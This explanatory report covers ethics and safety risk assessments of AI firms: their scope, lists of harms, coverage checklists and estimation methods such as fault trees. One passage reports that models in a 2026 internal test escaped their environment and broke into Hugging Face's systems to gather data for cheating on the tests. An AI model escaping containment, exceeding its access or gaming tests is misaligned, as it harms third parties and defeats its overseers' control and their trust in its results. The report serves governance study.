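# Ethics and safety risk assessments of AI firms: what they should cover, who should carry them out, and whether they change what firms do

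## What is an ethics and safety risk assessment of an AI firm?

An ethics and safety risk assessment of an AI firm is a structured judgement of what harm the whole company could cause, through its models, products and internal use of AI, and whether its precautions are good enough. Safety covers injury, damage and catastrophe, while ethics covers people's rights and how fairly the firm's systems treat them, including harms that leave nobody physically hurt, such as a hiring tool that marks down women. The firm's staff or outsiders may carry out the assessment. The firm may be a frontier developer, which trains AI models at or near the limit of current capability (such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Anthropic), or an ordinary business that builds a product on a model somebody else trained.

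An ethics and safety risk assessment of an AI firm concerns risks to people and society. Companies have long assessed risks, but mostly risks to themselves. *AI assurance?* (2023), the Ada Lovelace Institute's survey of assessment methods, recommends asking whom each risk threatens, because a technology company may have its finances or reputation in mind when the public is thinking of people and society.

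In spring 2023, for a survey from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance*, Schuett and colleagues (2023) sent 92 experts a list of 50 practices that companies trying to build human-level AI might adopt. Of the 51 who replied, 98% agreed that such companies should assess risks before deploying a model, and none disagreed. This is weaker evidence of consensus than it appears, because the researchers chose people already expert in AI safety and governance and suspected that their abstract wording had raised agreement. Respondents could favour a risk assessment without agreeing on what it should include or who could stop a launch because of it. About a quarter of them answered "I don't know" on enterprise risk management, the item closest to assessing a company as a whole.

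### The basic vocabulary

Most of the terms come from product and workplace safety. ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), a guide for people who write safety standards, defines harm as injury to people or damage to their health, to property or to the environment. It defines a hazard as a potential source of harm, and risk as the combination of the harm's likelihood and severity. OPSS, Britain's product-safety regulator, applies "hazard" to processes and activities as well as objects, so a careless procedure for releasing software can be a hazard.

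*Understanding risk assessment*, a beginner's guide from IOSH, a professional body for workplace safety, uses the example of a wet floor. The floor is the hazard, and the harm could be a visitor's broken wrist. The likelihood depends on how many people cross the floor, how often one of them slips, and whether that person can grab a handrail. A safeguard is any measure that lowers a risk, such as a warning sign or a mop. IOSH rates the risk as moderate with only the sign in place, and its remedy is to clean up the spill at once and review the cleaning procedures. The chance of a fall that still remains is the residual risk. Residual risk rarely reaches zero, so ISO/IEC define safety as freedom from intolerable risk rather than from all risk.

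If an AI model can find and exploit flaws in software, that capability is the hazard. The harm might be that an attacker uses the model to shut down a hospital's computers and the hospital has to turn patients away. Severity depends on how many hospitals go down and for how long. Likelihood depends on how many people can reach the model, how often an attacker gets past its filters, and how quickly the victims notice. Filters, identity checks and monitoring are the safeguards, and the attacks that still get through make up the residual risk. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) includes a sample risk register, which is a list of a firm's risks ranked by likelihood and impact. Catastrophic cyberattack through outside misuse scores 15, and the risk that the firm's own tests miss a dangerous capability scores 10.

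The ISO/IEC definition of harm is too narrow for the ethics part of an assessment. It covers physical injuries such as a broken wrist, but not the harm to a woman whom a hiring tool marks down. The Ada Lovelace Institute's catalogue of AI harms adds harms to equality, infringements of human rights and harms to society at large. An assessor has to decide at the start whether these count.

### The assessment cycle

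Standards differ a little in how they divide the work. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) describes five stages: planning, identification, analysis, evaluation and mitigation. Recording and review happen alongside them.

The firm first sets the scope of the assessment by specifying which systems and activities it will examine, who uses them, and for what. ISO/IEC include "reasonably foreseeable misuse", so a firm cannot exclude the hospital attack just because its terms of service forbid it. At this stage the firm also sets a risk threshold, which is the level of risk above which it must act or stop. It is important to set the threshold in advance because a firm that waits for the results can always choose one just above them.

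Next the firm identifies what could go wrong. For ordinary workplaces, *Steps needed to manage risk*, guidance from Britain's workplace-safety regulator, HSE, recommends walking round the premises, reading old accident records and asking the workers. An AI firm has less evidence to draw on. Ziosi and colleagues point out that public databases of AI incidents rely largely on voluntary reports and so favour events that drew attention. They also find that frontier developers concentrate on what a model can do and pay less attention to how people will access it and what other software it will connect to.

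The firm then estimates the likelihood and severity of the harm and compares the risk with the limit. If the risk is too high, the firm adds safeguards and estimates again until the risk is tolerable. ISO/IEC rank designing out the hazard first, guards and protective devices second, and information for the user last, because guards fail and people ignore instructions. For the hacking model, the equivalents might be training it never to acquire the skill, filtering its output, and publishing a policy against misuse. A new safeguard can also create a new risk, which the firm has to assess too.

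The assessment should end in a decision. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) lists several options: deploy or block the system, give it more or less autonomy, pass a case to a human reviewer, or undo a change. Koessler and Schuett (2023), in *Risk assessment at AGI companies*, add that a company needs structures to ensure that the results affect what it does, since even a competent assessment can have no effect. HSE likewise warns employers not to "rely purely on paperwork". Finally, the firm records its findings and repeats the assessment whenever something changes. A shop may need to do this after getting new equipment or having a near miss, while an AI company may change its models and filters so often that a conclusion becomes misleading within weeks.

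### Evaluation, risk assessment, impact assessment and audit

People often use these four terms interchangeably, and official usage adds to the confusion. Canada's government requires its departments to complete an "algorithmic impact assessment", which the Ada Lovelace Institute describes as a risk assessment tool. In 2023 it was an online questionnaire with 48 questions about risks and 33 about mitigations.

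An evaluation is a test of what a model can do or tends to do. It might show that a model breaks into seven of ten practice networks. That number is not a risk. It carries no information about who will have access, what the safeguards will stop or how much damage a real attack would cause, and Ziosi and colleagues conclude that evaluation results "alone cannot express risk". A risk assessment takes the seven out of ten as one input, adds the missing estimates and compares the outcome with a limit. (Confusingly, safety engineers use "risk evaluation" for the comparison itself. AI companies nearly always mean the test.)

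An impact assessment is a study of a system's effects on particular people, their rights and society, usually made before the system is in use. It can count benefits as well as harms. If a hospital plans to let software decide which patients a doctor sees first, the assessor asks which patients would wait longer and whether they could challenge the result. In a version designed for Britain's National Health Service, a panel of patients, doctors and nurses takes part in the judgement.

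An audit is a check against stated claims or standards by someone who is independent of the people audited and has access to evidence the public cannot see. An auditor might find out whether the company ran the ten break-in tests, and whether the model it tested is the one it sells. Auditors often establish how far others can rely on an existing estimate of risk, rather than producing the estimate themselves.

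### Four older practices

The cycle comes from safety engineering. Builders of aircraft and nuclear plants analyse hazards before anything fails, and they treat safety as a property of the whole system, including its operators and managers. Koessler and Schuett reviewed methods used in finance, aviation, nuclear power and biological laboratories and picked out ten that AI developers could adopt, but cautioned that these would not suffice for catastrophic risks. This is partly because engineers designed many such methods for machines with a definite purpose and predictable behaviour, which general-purpose models lack. Aircraft engineers also know from long experience how often a given part fails, whereas many AI safeguards are too new to have such a record.

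The principle of studying a project's effects before committing to it comes from environmental impact assessment, which American federal agencies have had to carry out since 1970 for major projects that could significantly affect the environment. Human-rights impact assessment applies the same principle to people's rights. Outside specialists often do this work, as the consultancy BSR did in 2019 for a Google tool that recognises celebrities' faces. Both practices direct attention to people who are not the firm's customers, but neither ensures that anyone acts on the findings.

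Research ethics review contributes the power to block a project. Universities and hospitals send proposed studies on human subjects to a committee, which can demand changes or refuse permission before the study starts. In the GovAI survey, 98% of respondents wanted AI companies to review research internally before publishing it, and two people independently suggested an internal review board, which the survey had not listed. The analogy is imperfect because volunteers in a medical trial consent to take part, whereas most of the people a widely used model affects never agreed to its use.

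Financial audit is the model for giving outsiders access to a firm's confidential information. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, say it proves that independent professionals can examine highly sensitive records and publish a conclusion that people outside the firm can use. They draw warnings from it too. Auditors failed at Enron and Wirecard, which both collapsed in accounting scandals, and Brundage and colleagues connect such failures with auditors' dependence on a few large clients. The public also tends to believe that a clean audit rules out fraud, which is more than auditors promise.

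### Why the firm is a useful unit

Most outside tests of AI cover one model or product at a time. Brundage and colleagues argue that it is better to assess the whole company, because a firm can do harm with a model it has never released. Its staff may use an experimental version with fewer restrictions and wider permissions than any customer gets. A thief who copies a model's weights, the learned numbers that make it work, can run it without the filters around the public product. At least two frontier developers have lost AI research secrets to theft. A company's decision-making can also lead to harm, since a worrying test result may change nothing if nobody has clear authority to delay a launch.

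Brundage and colleagues use the term "abstraction error" for the mistake of judging the whole from a part. An assessor who makes this mistake can draw a wrong conclusion about a firm from correct findings about one part of it. For example, an auditor may pass the flagship product and miss a riskier version that the company built for a single client. An audit can also be accurate when it is done but out of date a week later, because the company has loosened a filter or connected the model to a new tool. Parts that are harmless separately can be dangerous together, as when a program breaks a cyberattack into small requests, none of which looks suspicious. Similarly, a company may guard its public service well but leave its training computers exposed.

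Brundage and colleagues concede that a company-level judgement is hard to reach, and it still depends on tests of individual models for much of its evidence. Businesses that build on other companies' models face a further limit. A shop with a customer-service chatbot, for example, can examine what data it passes to the model, what the bot may promise, and who handles complaints, but it cannot inspect how the developer trained the model or guards it. Brundage and colleagues therefore hold that an audit of such a firm is fully credible only if someone has also audited the underlying model.

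### The main instruments today

The contents of a firm-level assessment are usually spread over four instruments rather than collected in one document, and the law has begun to require some of them. Laws passed in California, New York and Illinois require large frontier developers to publish and follow a safety framework (DLA Piper, 2026). Illinois also requires these developers to send the state regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, according to the Illinois Senate Republicans. The state's audit duty applies from 1 January 2028 (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*). In the European Union, the AI Act's rules for the high-risk systems listed in Annex III apply from 2 December 2027, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a page from Slovenia's communications regulator, AKOS.

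| Instrument | What it contains | Who writes it | Voluntary or required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | The dangerous capabilities a company looks for, and what it will do if it finds them | The developer | Began as voluntary; California, New York and Illinois have made it a duty for large frontier developers |
| Risk report | A periodic written argument about how large the company's risks are at a given date, with the evidence | The developer | Mostly voluntary; Illinois will require summaries on internal use |
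| Impact assessment | Effects of a system on particular people, their rights and society | The organisation that builds or uses the system, or a specialist it hires | Required of Canadian federal departments, and for some uses of personal data in the EU and UK; otherwise mostly voluntary |
| Audit | An independent check of the company's claims or its compliance | An outside auditor | Mostly voluntary; Illinois will require one a year from frontier developers with revenue above $500 million |

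## Which harms, and which of the firm's activities, should it cover?

Before estimating anything, an assessor has to decide which kinds of harm count and where in the firm to look for them. Governments, standards bodies and researchers have published lists of harms that differ a good deal. Several of the best-known lists have no clear place for the hiring tool that marks down women, though few people would deny that it does harm.

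### The EU Code of Practice

The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is a voluntary way for developers to comply with the AI Act. Independent experts led the drafting for the European Commission. The safety chapter, available online as the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, applies only to providers of the most advanced models, and the drafters assumed there would be 5 to 15 such providers. It covers "systemic" risks, roughly those that arise from the most advanced capabilities and can spread widely.

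A developer that signs the Code must always examine four risks:

- **Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents.** A model could make it much easier to design, acquire or use such weapons, or make their effects much worse.
- **Loss of control.** People could lose the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model.
- **Cyber offence.** A model could enable large and sophisticated attacks, including attacks on critical infrastructure.
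- **Harmful manipulation.** Persuasion, deception or personal targeting could distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or of people who make high-stakes decisions.

The developer must also list other possible risks, starting from five broad types: risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. It can draw on the Code's examples, which include major accidents, loss of privacy, discrimination, environmental damage and concentration of power. It adds what it knows from similar models, serious incidents and near misses. It then analyses each possible risk, keeps those that are systemic, and writes scenarios for how each could come about.

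The analysis can exclude many risks. To count as systemic, a risk must be specific to the most advanced capabilities, have a significant impact on the European market, and be able to spread at scale through the businesses that build on the model. Unfair ranking of job applicants doesn't meet the first condition, because a fairly simple program can do it, so a developer could properly leave out the hiring tool after considering it as the Code requires. The Code is also stricter about the four fixed risks. For those, the developer must define measurable levels of risk in terms of what the model can do, while for other risks it may use different criteria if such levels are unsuitable.

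### Categories for auditors

Brundage and colleagues wrote their list for outside auditors and limited it to four categories of harm that can be linked directly to something an AI company did or failed to do. Intentional misuse includes cyberattacks, weapons, fraud, disinformation, and sexual images of children or non-consenting adults. Unintended system behaviour covers loss of control and accidents, such as a system permanently deleting important files. Information security covers sabotage and the theft of models, research or customer data. Emergent social phenomena are harms that arise between people and AI systems but don't fit either misuse or malfunction, such as emotional dependence on a chatbot, psychosis brought on by a chatbot, and encouragement of self-harm.

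They deliberately leave out structural risks, such as the gradual loss of skills as people hand analytical work to AI, or a society that can no longer cope with a power cut, though they do not oppose auditing them. The hiring tool might count as unintended behaviour, but that category is for behaviour that could plausibly cause large-scale harm, and it does not explicitly list discrimination.

Brundage and colleagues checked the categories against the 300 most recent entries in the AI Incident Database. Every incident fitted except those involving systems that are not general-purpose, such as Waymo's driverless cars, and those that did no very significant harm, such as invented citations in a book on machine learning. This check can miss harms that nobody reports. For example, a woman whom a hiring tool rejects may never learn that software ranked her, and her case is then unlikely to reach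 a public database.

The same paper uses its categories to compare other lists. In that comparison, the EU Code covers the first three categories fully and emergent social effects in part. Company policies cover information security fully and the other three only in part. The frontier AI laws of California and New York omit emergent social effects.

The companies' own lists of risks were narrow in 2025, when the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, compared their safety frameworks with the Code. Anthropic prioritised weapons and AI that does AI research by itself, with cyberattacks as an emerging concern. OpenAI tracked biological and chemical risks, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. Meta's most urgent concerns were cybersecurity and chemical and biological weapons. Google DeepMind's list was broader and included harmful manipulation. The institute found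 no public framework from DeepSeek, Z.ai or Alibaba Cloud. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by a non-profit that evaluates AI models, noted that NVIDIA and Cohere emphasised risks in particular domains of use rather than catastrophe alone.

### Lists that start from people's rights

Other lists start with the people a system affects. Article 27 of the AI Act, *Fundamental rights impact assessment for high-risk AI systems*, applies to certain organisations that use AI, rather than to the developers who supply it. Public bodies and private providers of public services must carry out the assessment before they start using most kinds of high-risk system. Firms that use AI to judge people's creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance must also carry it out.

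Under the text on the European Commission's *Article 27* page, the organisation must describe how, for how long and how often it will use the system. It must then identify the groups of people the system is likely to affect and the specific harms they could suffer. It must also set out who will oversee the system and what will happen if something goes wrong, including how people can complain. These requirements concern one use in one place and do not include a list of harms.

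Surprisingly, Article 27 requires a public hospital that uses the hiring tool to assess it, but not an ordinary shop that uses the same tool, because the shop is not a public body and is not using the tool for lending or insurance. *Assessing Fundamental Rights Risks in High-Risk AI Systems* (Riehle, 2026) summarises a study in which the EU's Fundamental Rights Agency interviewed developers, vendors and users of AI. The study examined critical areas including employment, education, migration, policing and social benefits.

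HUDERIA, a method that the Council of Europe's committee on AI adopted in 2024, is broader because it covers democracy and the rule of law as well as human rights. An assessor would ask, for example, whether software that summarises evidence for judges could make trials less fair. The method has four parts: an analysis of context and risk factors, consultation with the people affected, an assessment of possible harms, and a plan for reducing them. The assessor judges each harm by how serious and how likely it is, how many people it affects, and whether it can be reversed. HUDERIA is voluntary guidance.

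ISO/IEC 42005, an international standard from 2025, is guidance too. It covers both the benefits and the harms of an AI system for individuals, groups and society. The assessor records the system's purpose, data, model and setting, identifies the people it affects, and considers matters such as fairness, privacy, safety, transparency and the environment. The assessor also records system failures and foreseeable misuse. Both HUDERIA and ISO/IEC 42005 would cover the hiring tool, whoever used it.

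All three approaches work best when somebody knows what the system is for. The shop can name the jobs it is filling and the people who apply, but the developer of a general-purpose model cannot do this for every customer. Ziosi and colleagues similarly point out that most AI risk management standards predate frontier AI and assume a narrow system. The rights-based methods also don't examine whether someone could steal the model or whether an unreleased version could escape its test environment. A firm-level assessment of a frontier developer therefore needs both kinds of list.

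### The firm's activities

A good list of harms is of little use if the assessor applies it only to the firm's public products. Brundage and colleagues recommend examining a company's models and systems, its computing hardware, and its governance. An assessment that covers ethics must also examine the firm's suppliers, its choice of customers, and what it publishes.

Training can do harm before anyone uses the model. For example, exhaust from a data centre's gas turbines reaches the people who live nearby. Hardware records are useful evidence because much of a company's risk may come from a large training run it never announced. A company that cannot say how it used its computing power may not understand its own activities, or may be hiding something.

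Internal deployment and testing caused one of the best-known AI incidents of 2026. OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a closed test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, to collect data that would help them cheat on the tests. An assessor who had examined only OpenAI's public products would have missed this risk. *Who Is AI Risk For?* (Domino and Weedon, 2026) argues that early accounts focused on the "rogue" model and paid too little attention to the people who had designed the exercise.

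Once a model is released, some of its users will be vulnerable. A chatbot may encourage a distressed teenager to self-harm, even though nobody is misusing it. Changes after release can also add dangers that the original assessment did not cover. If a company connects the chatbot to its customers' file storage, a mistake that would once have produced a wrong answer may now delete a small business's only set of accounts.

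Security failures can hurt customers directly. Someone who steals a chatbot's records may find conversations about an illness or an affair and use them for blackmail. This risk applies to small firms that store such conversations as well as to the model's developer, but only the developer has valuable model weights to protect.

An assessment can easily overlook the supply of data and labour because the harm often happens at a contractor. *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour* (Perrigo, 2023), a Time magazine investigation, described people who labelled violent and sexual text so that OpenAI could filter it. The four workers interviewed said the job had left them mentally scarred. Customers can also use a harmless model for a harmful purpose. EPIC's *Assessing the Assessments* (2025), a report from an American privacy group, lists surveillance pricing among the harms of unchecked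 data collection. A developer that sells to a retailer might therefore help it charge more to shoppers whose data suggest they cannot go elsewhere.

Deciding what research to publish is harder, because other researchers need details to check a result. But a paper that explains how to remove the safeguards from a freely available image model could help a schoolboy make sexual pictures of a classmate. Developers already withhold some details of how attackers might use AI to build weapons, because they fear that publishing them would help attackers.

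Governance determines whether anyone acts on a warning. According to Domino and Weedon, OpenAI later acknowledged that an internal team had noticed in May that an agent from the Hugging Face experiment was reaching the internet. The independent investigation of the incident described several human decisions that had contributed to it, but left governance out of its scope.

### Should the list be narrow or broad?

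People have argued for several years about how broadly to define AI safety. In 2024, Semafor's *The risks of expanding the definition of ‘AI safety’* quoted a critic who thought it was a confusion to group human extinction with diversity in AI-generated pictures. It also quoted Alondra Nelson, who had led work on the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights and held that safe AI must also protect human rights, social justice and democracy. People who design outside checks now face the same question. *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream*, by Fathom, a group that promotes such checks, treats it as an open question whether they should cover only catastrophic risk or also ordinary harm to people and property.

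Supporters of a narrow list usually begin with severity. OpenAI's 2025 framework defined severe harm as the death of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage, and Meta concentrated on outcomes that were catastrophic, irreparable and newly possible because of AI. Nobody can compensate the victims of a pandemic afterwards, so it makes sense to spend most of the effort on preventing one. This is a reason to put catastrophes first, but not to ignore everything else. Small risks can also add up across many users. If a chatbot had a billion users and its advice killed one in every 100,000 of them, 10,000 people would die, which would meet the death toll in OpenAI's definition without any weapon or cyberattack.

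Difficulty of measurement is a weaker reason to exclude a harm than it first appears. Anthropic left persuasion out of its 2025 commitments because it considered the capability "not yet sufficiently understood", but Google DeepMind included harmful manipulation in the same year, and the EU Code requires firms to cover it. Some ordinary harms are easier to measure than catastrophic ones. If a hiring tool shortlists 30 of every 100 men and 18 of every 100 women, it shortlists women at 60% of the men's rate. The gap does not prove discrimination by itself, but it gives the assessor a place to start looking. No comparable count exists for loss of control. *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026), from the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), an American digital-rights organisation, points out that there is little agreement about which risks are key, and tests that reliably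 measure what assessors want remain very hard to build. Difficulty of measurement is a stronger reason to exclude the broadest harms, such as a slow decline in people's skills, because it is hard to separate one firm's contribution from everyone else's.

A better argument for a narrow scope is that a team covering forty risks may write a paragraph on each and investigate none of them properly. Yet a narrow scope can also make an assessment useless. CDT's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) gives the example of New York City's 2021 law on audits of AI hiring tools, which appears to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour much. The law applies only to tools that substantially assist or replace human discretion, so an employer who leaves the real decision to a recruiter may fall outside it. But this example concerns which tools a law covers, so it does not show that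 an assessment limited to a list of catastrophes would fail in the same way.

The case for a broad list is that a narrow one misses common harms to identifiable people. Domino and Weedon argue that lists of risks are never neutral, because somebody with a purpose chose what to name and measure. They say words such as "mitigation" and "safeguard" draw attention to technical fixes and away from who is accountable and how victims obtain a remedy. CDT warns that a badly designed system of outside assessment could miss the most important causes of risk, neglect the harms that most affect people, or protect AI companies more than the public. A firm that passes a narrow check on biological weapons could present the result as proof that its products are safe in general.

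The evidence partly supports this case. Two state laws omit emergent social effects, and company policies cover them only in part. EPIC also describes decision systems in employment, health care and housing that deeply affect people while giving them little information. But a harm may be missing from a safety framework because another team handles it, or because privacy and discrimination law already applies. The developer may also be the wrong party to deal with it. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *A Conceptual Model to Guide AI Risk Governance Strategies* recommends asking whether to intervene in the data, the model, the application or the surrounding policies, and who has the right expertise at each point. In the hiring case, the employer can see who applied and who got an interview, which the developer usually cannot.

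On balance, a firm should search broadly for harms and then choose which to study closely. Listing a harm takes little effort, but studying it properly may take months, so the depth of study should depend on how severe the harm is, how many people it could reach and how much the firm can do about it. The EU Code works in roughly this way, but it drops any risk that does not come from the most advanced capabilities. That may suit rules for frontier models, but an ethics and safety assessment of a whole firm should record the hiring tool even if it is up to the employer to fix the problem.

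### Harm to AI systems

Some people would extend the list to the AI systems themselves, although nobody knows whether these have interests that could be harmed. *Can AI 'feel' pain?* (Business Standard, October 2026) reports that on 8 October 2026 Anthropic announced a ban on "sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior" towards its models, effective from 12 November. The ban applies only in extreme cases, and not to research, dark creative themes or ordinary frustration. Anthropic has said that it is highly uncertain whether its models have moral status. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, argues that AI systems are not conscious and do not suffer. *Anthropic wants to protect its AI's feelings* (TechSpot, December 2026) reports that he later called protecting their welfare "very dangerous". He argues that a company that tells its models in training that their welfare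 matters will find them very hard to control. An assessor should consider that argument separately from the ban, which covers how customers behave rather than how models are trained. A frontier developer can reasonably list moral status as unresolved, name someone to follow the evidence, and check whether anything it teaches its models about their own welfare makes them harder to control.

### A coverage checklist

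The checklist below combines the lists of harms with the firm's activities. For each item, the assessor should either answer the question or write down why it does not apply. Businesses that build on another company's model will find some answers hard to get. Future of Privacy Forum's *AI Governance Behind the Scenes* (2025), a study of how organisations assess AI, found that many had trouble getting the information they needed from model developers. In such cases, the assessor should record the answer as unknown and not assume that the developer has dealt with the issue. Some organisations save effort by using one assessment for several comparable uses, but it is unclear when two uses are comparable enough. A chatbot that recommends shoes and one that recommends medicines should not share an assessment just because they run on the same model.

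| What to cover | Question to answer | Who needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Injury and damage | Could a wrong answer or action hurt someone, lose their money or destroy their data? | Every firm |
| Unfair treatment | Do results differ by sex, race, age or disability, and can people challenge them? | Every firm |
| Privacy and data security | What personal data does the system hold, and what could a thief do with it? | Every firm |
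| Dependence and self-harm | Could the system worsen the condition of a lonely or distressed user? | Every firm whose system converses with people |
| Foreseeable misuse | How could a customer or outsider use the system to hurt or cheat others? | Every firm |
| Internal use of AI | What can the staff's AI tools read, change or send without approval? | Every firm |
| Changes after release | Who checks the system again when its model, tools or filters change? | Every firm |
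| Data and labour supply | Where did the data come from, and how do contractors treat the people who label it? | Every firm for its own suppliers; frontier developers for the whole training process |
| Customers | Which buyers or uses will the firm refuse? | Every firm that sells AI products or services |
| Governance | Who can delay or stop a project, and how do warnings reach that person? | Every firm |
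| The underlying model | What has its developer disclosed about tests and safeguards, and what remains unknown? | Every firm that builds on another company's model |
| Weapons and large cyberattacks | How much would the model help an attacker? | Frontier developers |
| Loss of control | Could a model evade oversight or resist correction? | Frontier developers |
| Mass manipulation | Could the model shift the beliefs of large populations or of powerful people? | Frontier developers |
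| Training and computing | What is the company training, on which hardware, and at what cost to the neighbours? | Frontier developers |
| Unreleased models | What can staff and test systems do with versions that the public never sees? | Frontier developers |
| Theft of models and research | Who could copy the weights or tamper with training? | Frontier developers |
| Research publication | Could a paper or a released model help someone do harm? | Frontier developers |
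| Structural effects | How might wide use affect jobs, skills and the concentration of power? | Frontier developers |
| Moral status of AI systems | Who follows the evidence, and what would change the company's practice? | Frontier developers |

Brundage and colleagues also count a company as a frontier developer if it didn't train a model from scratch but significantly extends what an existing frontier model can do, through further training or major new features such as the ability to use tools. A software company that makes such a model much better at hacking would qualify, and should then answer the frontier developers' questions as well. Writing new instructions for a chatbot, as a recruitment agency might, would not be enough to qualify.

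## How does an assessor estimate a risk and decide whether it is acceptable?

An assessor has to turn a vague checklist entry such as "large cyberattacks" into a specific chain of events before estimating how often the whole chain will occur and how much harm it will do. The methods mostly come from older industries, but the estimates are much less reliable for AI, mainly because there are few past disasters to count. Setting the maximum acceptable risk is also a moral question, since the people who accept a risk often don't bear it themselves.

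### Building a scenario

A scenario is a short causal story that links an AI system to a harm. For attacks, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) recommends specifying the attacker, the target and the route of attack. For example, an assessor might replace "large cyberattacks" with "a criminal gang breaks into a small hospital through a flaw in its website, locks the patient records and demands a ransom". The assessor can then look for evidence on how many such gangs there are, how often they try and what hospitals usually lose.

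Koessler and Schuett describe two ways to find scenarios. An assessor can start with a new capability and ask what might follow from it, or start with a harm and keep asking what might cause it until the causes are specific enough to check.

People can only write down the dangers they can imagine, so *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) recommends that developers also let testers, including outsiders, look for dangers without a fixed list. It gives the example of a model that learned little dangerous biology in training but may still help an attacker who supplies the right documents in a long input.

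### Ranking risks with a matrix

A likelihood-severity matrix is the simplest way to compare scenarios. The assessor scores each one from 1 to 5 for both likelihood and severity, then multiplies the two scores. Ranking the scenarios by the result is often enough for a small firm to decide what to fix first. Koessler and Schuett strongly recommend matrices for setting priorities.

The scores are ranks, though, so multiplying them can give absurd results. A shop's chatbot that gives the wrong opening hours every day might score 5 for likelihood and 1 for severity, while a model that helps somebody start a pandemic might score 1 and 5. Both come to 5. Bands that each cover a factor of ten reduce the problem, but a matrix still can't show whether a risk is below a limit such as 1 in 1,000 a year.

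### Fault trees and event trees

To estimate the probability of a harm, the assessor breaks the scenario into steps. A fault tree starts from the harm and works back to the combinations of causes that could produce it. An event tree starts from a first event, such as a stolen password, and works forward through what could happen next. The assessor assigns a probability to each step and combines them into a probability for the whole scenario.

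If every step must succeed, the assessor multiplies the probabilities. An attack with five steps, each with an 80% chance of success, works about 33% of the time. If AI raises each step to 90%, the attack works about 59% of the time, nearly twice as often. But if one of the five steps has a 1% chance, the attack's overall chance can't exceed 1%, however much AI helps with the other four.

If any one of several routes is enough, the assessor instead calculates the chance that they all fail and subtracts it from 1. If a gang has a 30% chance of getting in with a fake email and an independent 20% chance of getting in through a software flaw, its chance of getting in by at least one of them is 1 − (0.7 × 0.8) = 0.44, or 44%. An assessor who considers only one route will underestimate the risk.

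Koessler and Schuett suspect that these trees are too simple on their own for catastrophic AI risks, which involve economic and political events as well as faulty parts. They suggest adding methods such as system-theoretic process analysis, which assessors use to look for ways safeguards may not have the desired effect. For example, a filter may correctly flag an attack on a Saturday but send the alert to an inbox that nobody reads until Monday.

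### A worked example

The figures in this example are invented. A developer wants to know how often its model will lead to a successful attack on a hospital, and has set a limit of 1 in 100 a year.

| Term | First estimate | If safeguards are weaker |
|---|---|---|
| Serious attempts a year | 20 | 20 |
| Chance that the model gives decisive help | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Chance that safeguards fail | 0.05 | 0.5 |
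| Chance that the attack succeeds | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Successful attacks a year | 0.002 (1 in 500) | 0.02 (1 in 50) |

On the first estimate, the model passes the test comfortably. If the safeguards fail half the time and everything else stays the same, the model fails. The result changes at a safeguard failure rate of 25%, so the developer needs good evidence that the rate is below that, not an exact figure.

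A tenfold error in any other term would have the same effect, so assessors should focus on the term they know least about. That may well be the rate at which safeguards fail. If testers try 20 attacks and none gets through, the true failure rate could still be about 14%, and real attackers may be more patient than the testers.

The same arithmetic works for ordinary products. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) sketches the yearly legal cost of a chatbot that reproduces copyrighted text. The calculation multiplies how often users try to get round the safeguards, what share of those attempts seek copyrighted material, how often the chatbot complies, how often a legal claim follows, and the usual damages. A benchmark supplies only the chatbot's rate of compliance, so the other figures have to come from usage data and legal records.

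### What multiplication leaves out

Multiplying the probabilities is correct only if each one assumes that the earlier steps have already happened. Suppose 19 of the 20 attempts come from amateurs who never get past the safeguards, and one comes from an expert team that always gets past them and then has a 40% chance of success. Averaged over all 20 attempts, safeguards still fail 5% of the time and attacks still succeed 2% of the time. The true figure is 1 × 0.10 × 1 × 0.4 = 0.04 a year, or 1 in 25. This is 20 times the first estimate, because the people who can get past the safeguards are also the ones who can carry out the attack.

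The terms can also affect each other. If word spreads that a model is useful to criminals, the number of attempts will rise. If somebody publishes a way to get past the filters, the filters may fail for everyone in the same week.

The result also doesn't measure how much damage an attack would do. A developer could multiply it by the average damage, but this would treat a small loss every year the same as a rare disaster with the same average yearly loss. *Dark Speculation* (2025) uses a model from insurance that estimates the number of events separately from the loss in each, so the assessor can see the chance of a ruinous year.

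Finally, errors in the four terms multiply, so if each term is three times too low, the product is 81 times too low. Assessors usually deal with this by Monte Carlo simulation. A computer picks a value for each term from its plausible range, multiplies the values, repeats this thousands of times and reports the spread of results. That spread is reliable only if the ranges chosen for the terms were realistic.

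### Asking experts for the numbers

When there are no records to count, assessors ask experts. In the method that Murray, Barrett and colleagues recommend, each expert first works alone and gives a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and how confident they are that the true value lies in that range. The experts then discuss their reasons and estimate again, and the assessor combines the answers.

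Estimating a risk by consulting experts takes a lot of work. For *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) asked 43 cybersecurity experts to take part, and nine agreed. A single scenario, ransomware against small firms, could require 50 sets of estimates from each expert. One expert gave a figure with AI that was a third of the starting figure without it, apparently because they had overlooked the starting figure.

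A recent trial gave a rare chance to check expert estimates against measured results. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* reports that researchers randomly assigned 153 novices to use either AI models or only the internet for laboratory tasks related to making a virus. After eight weeks, 5.2% of the AI group (about four people) had completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6% of the internet group (about five). The difference was not statistically significant.

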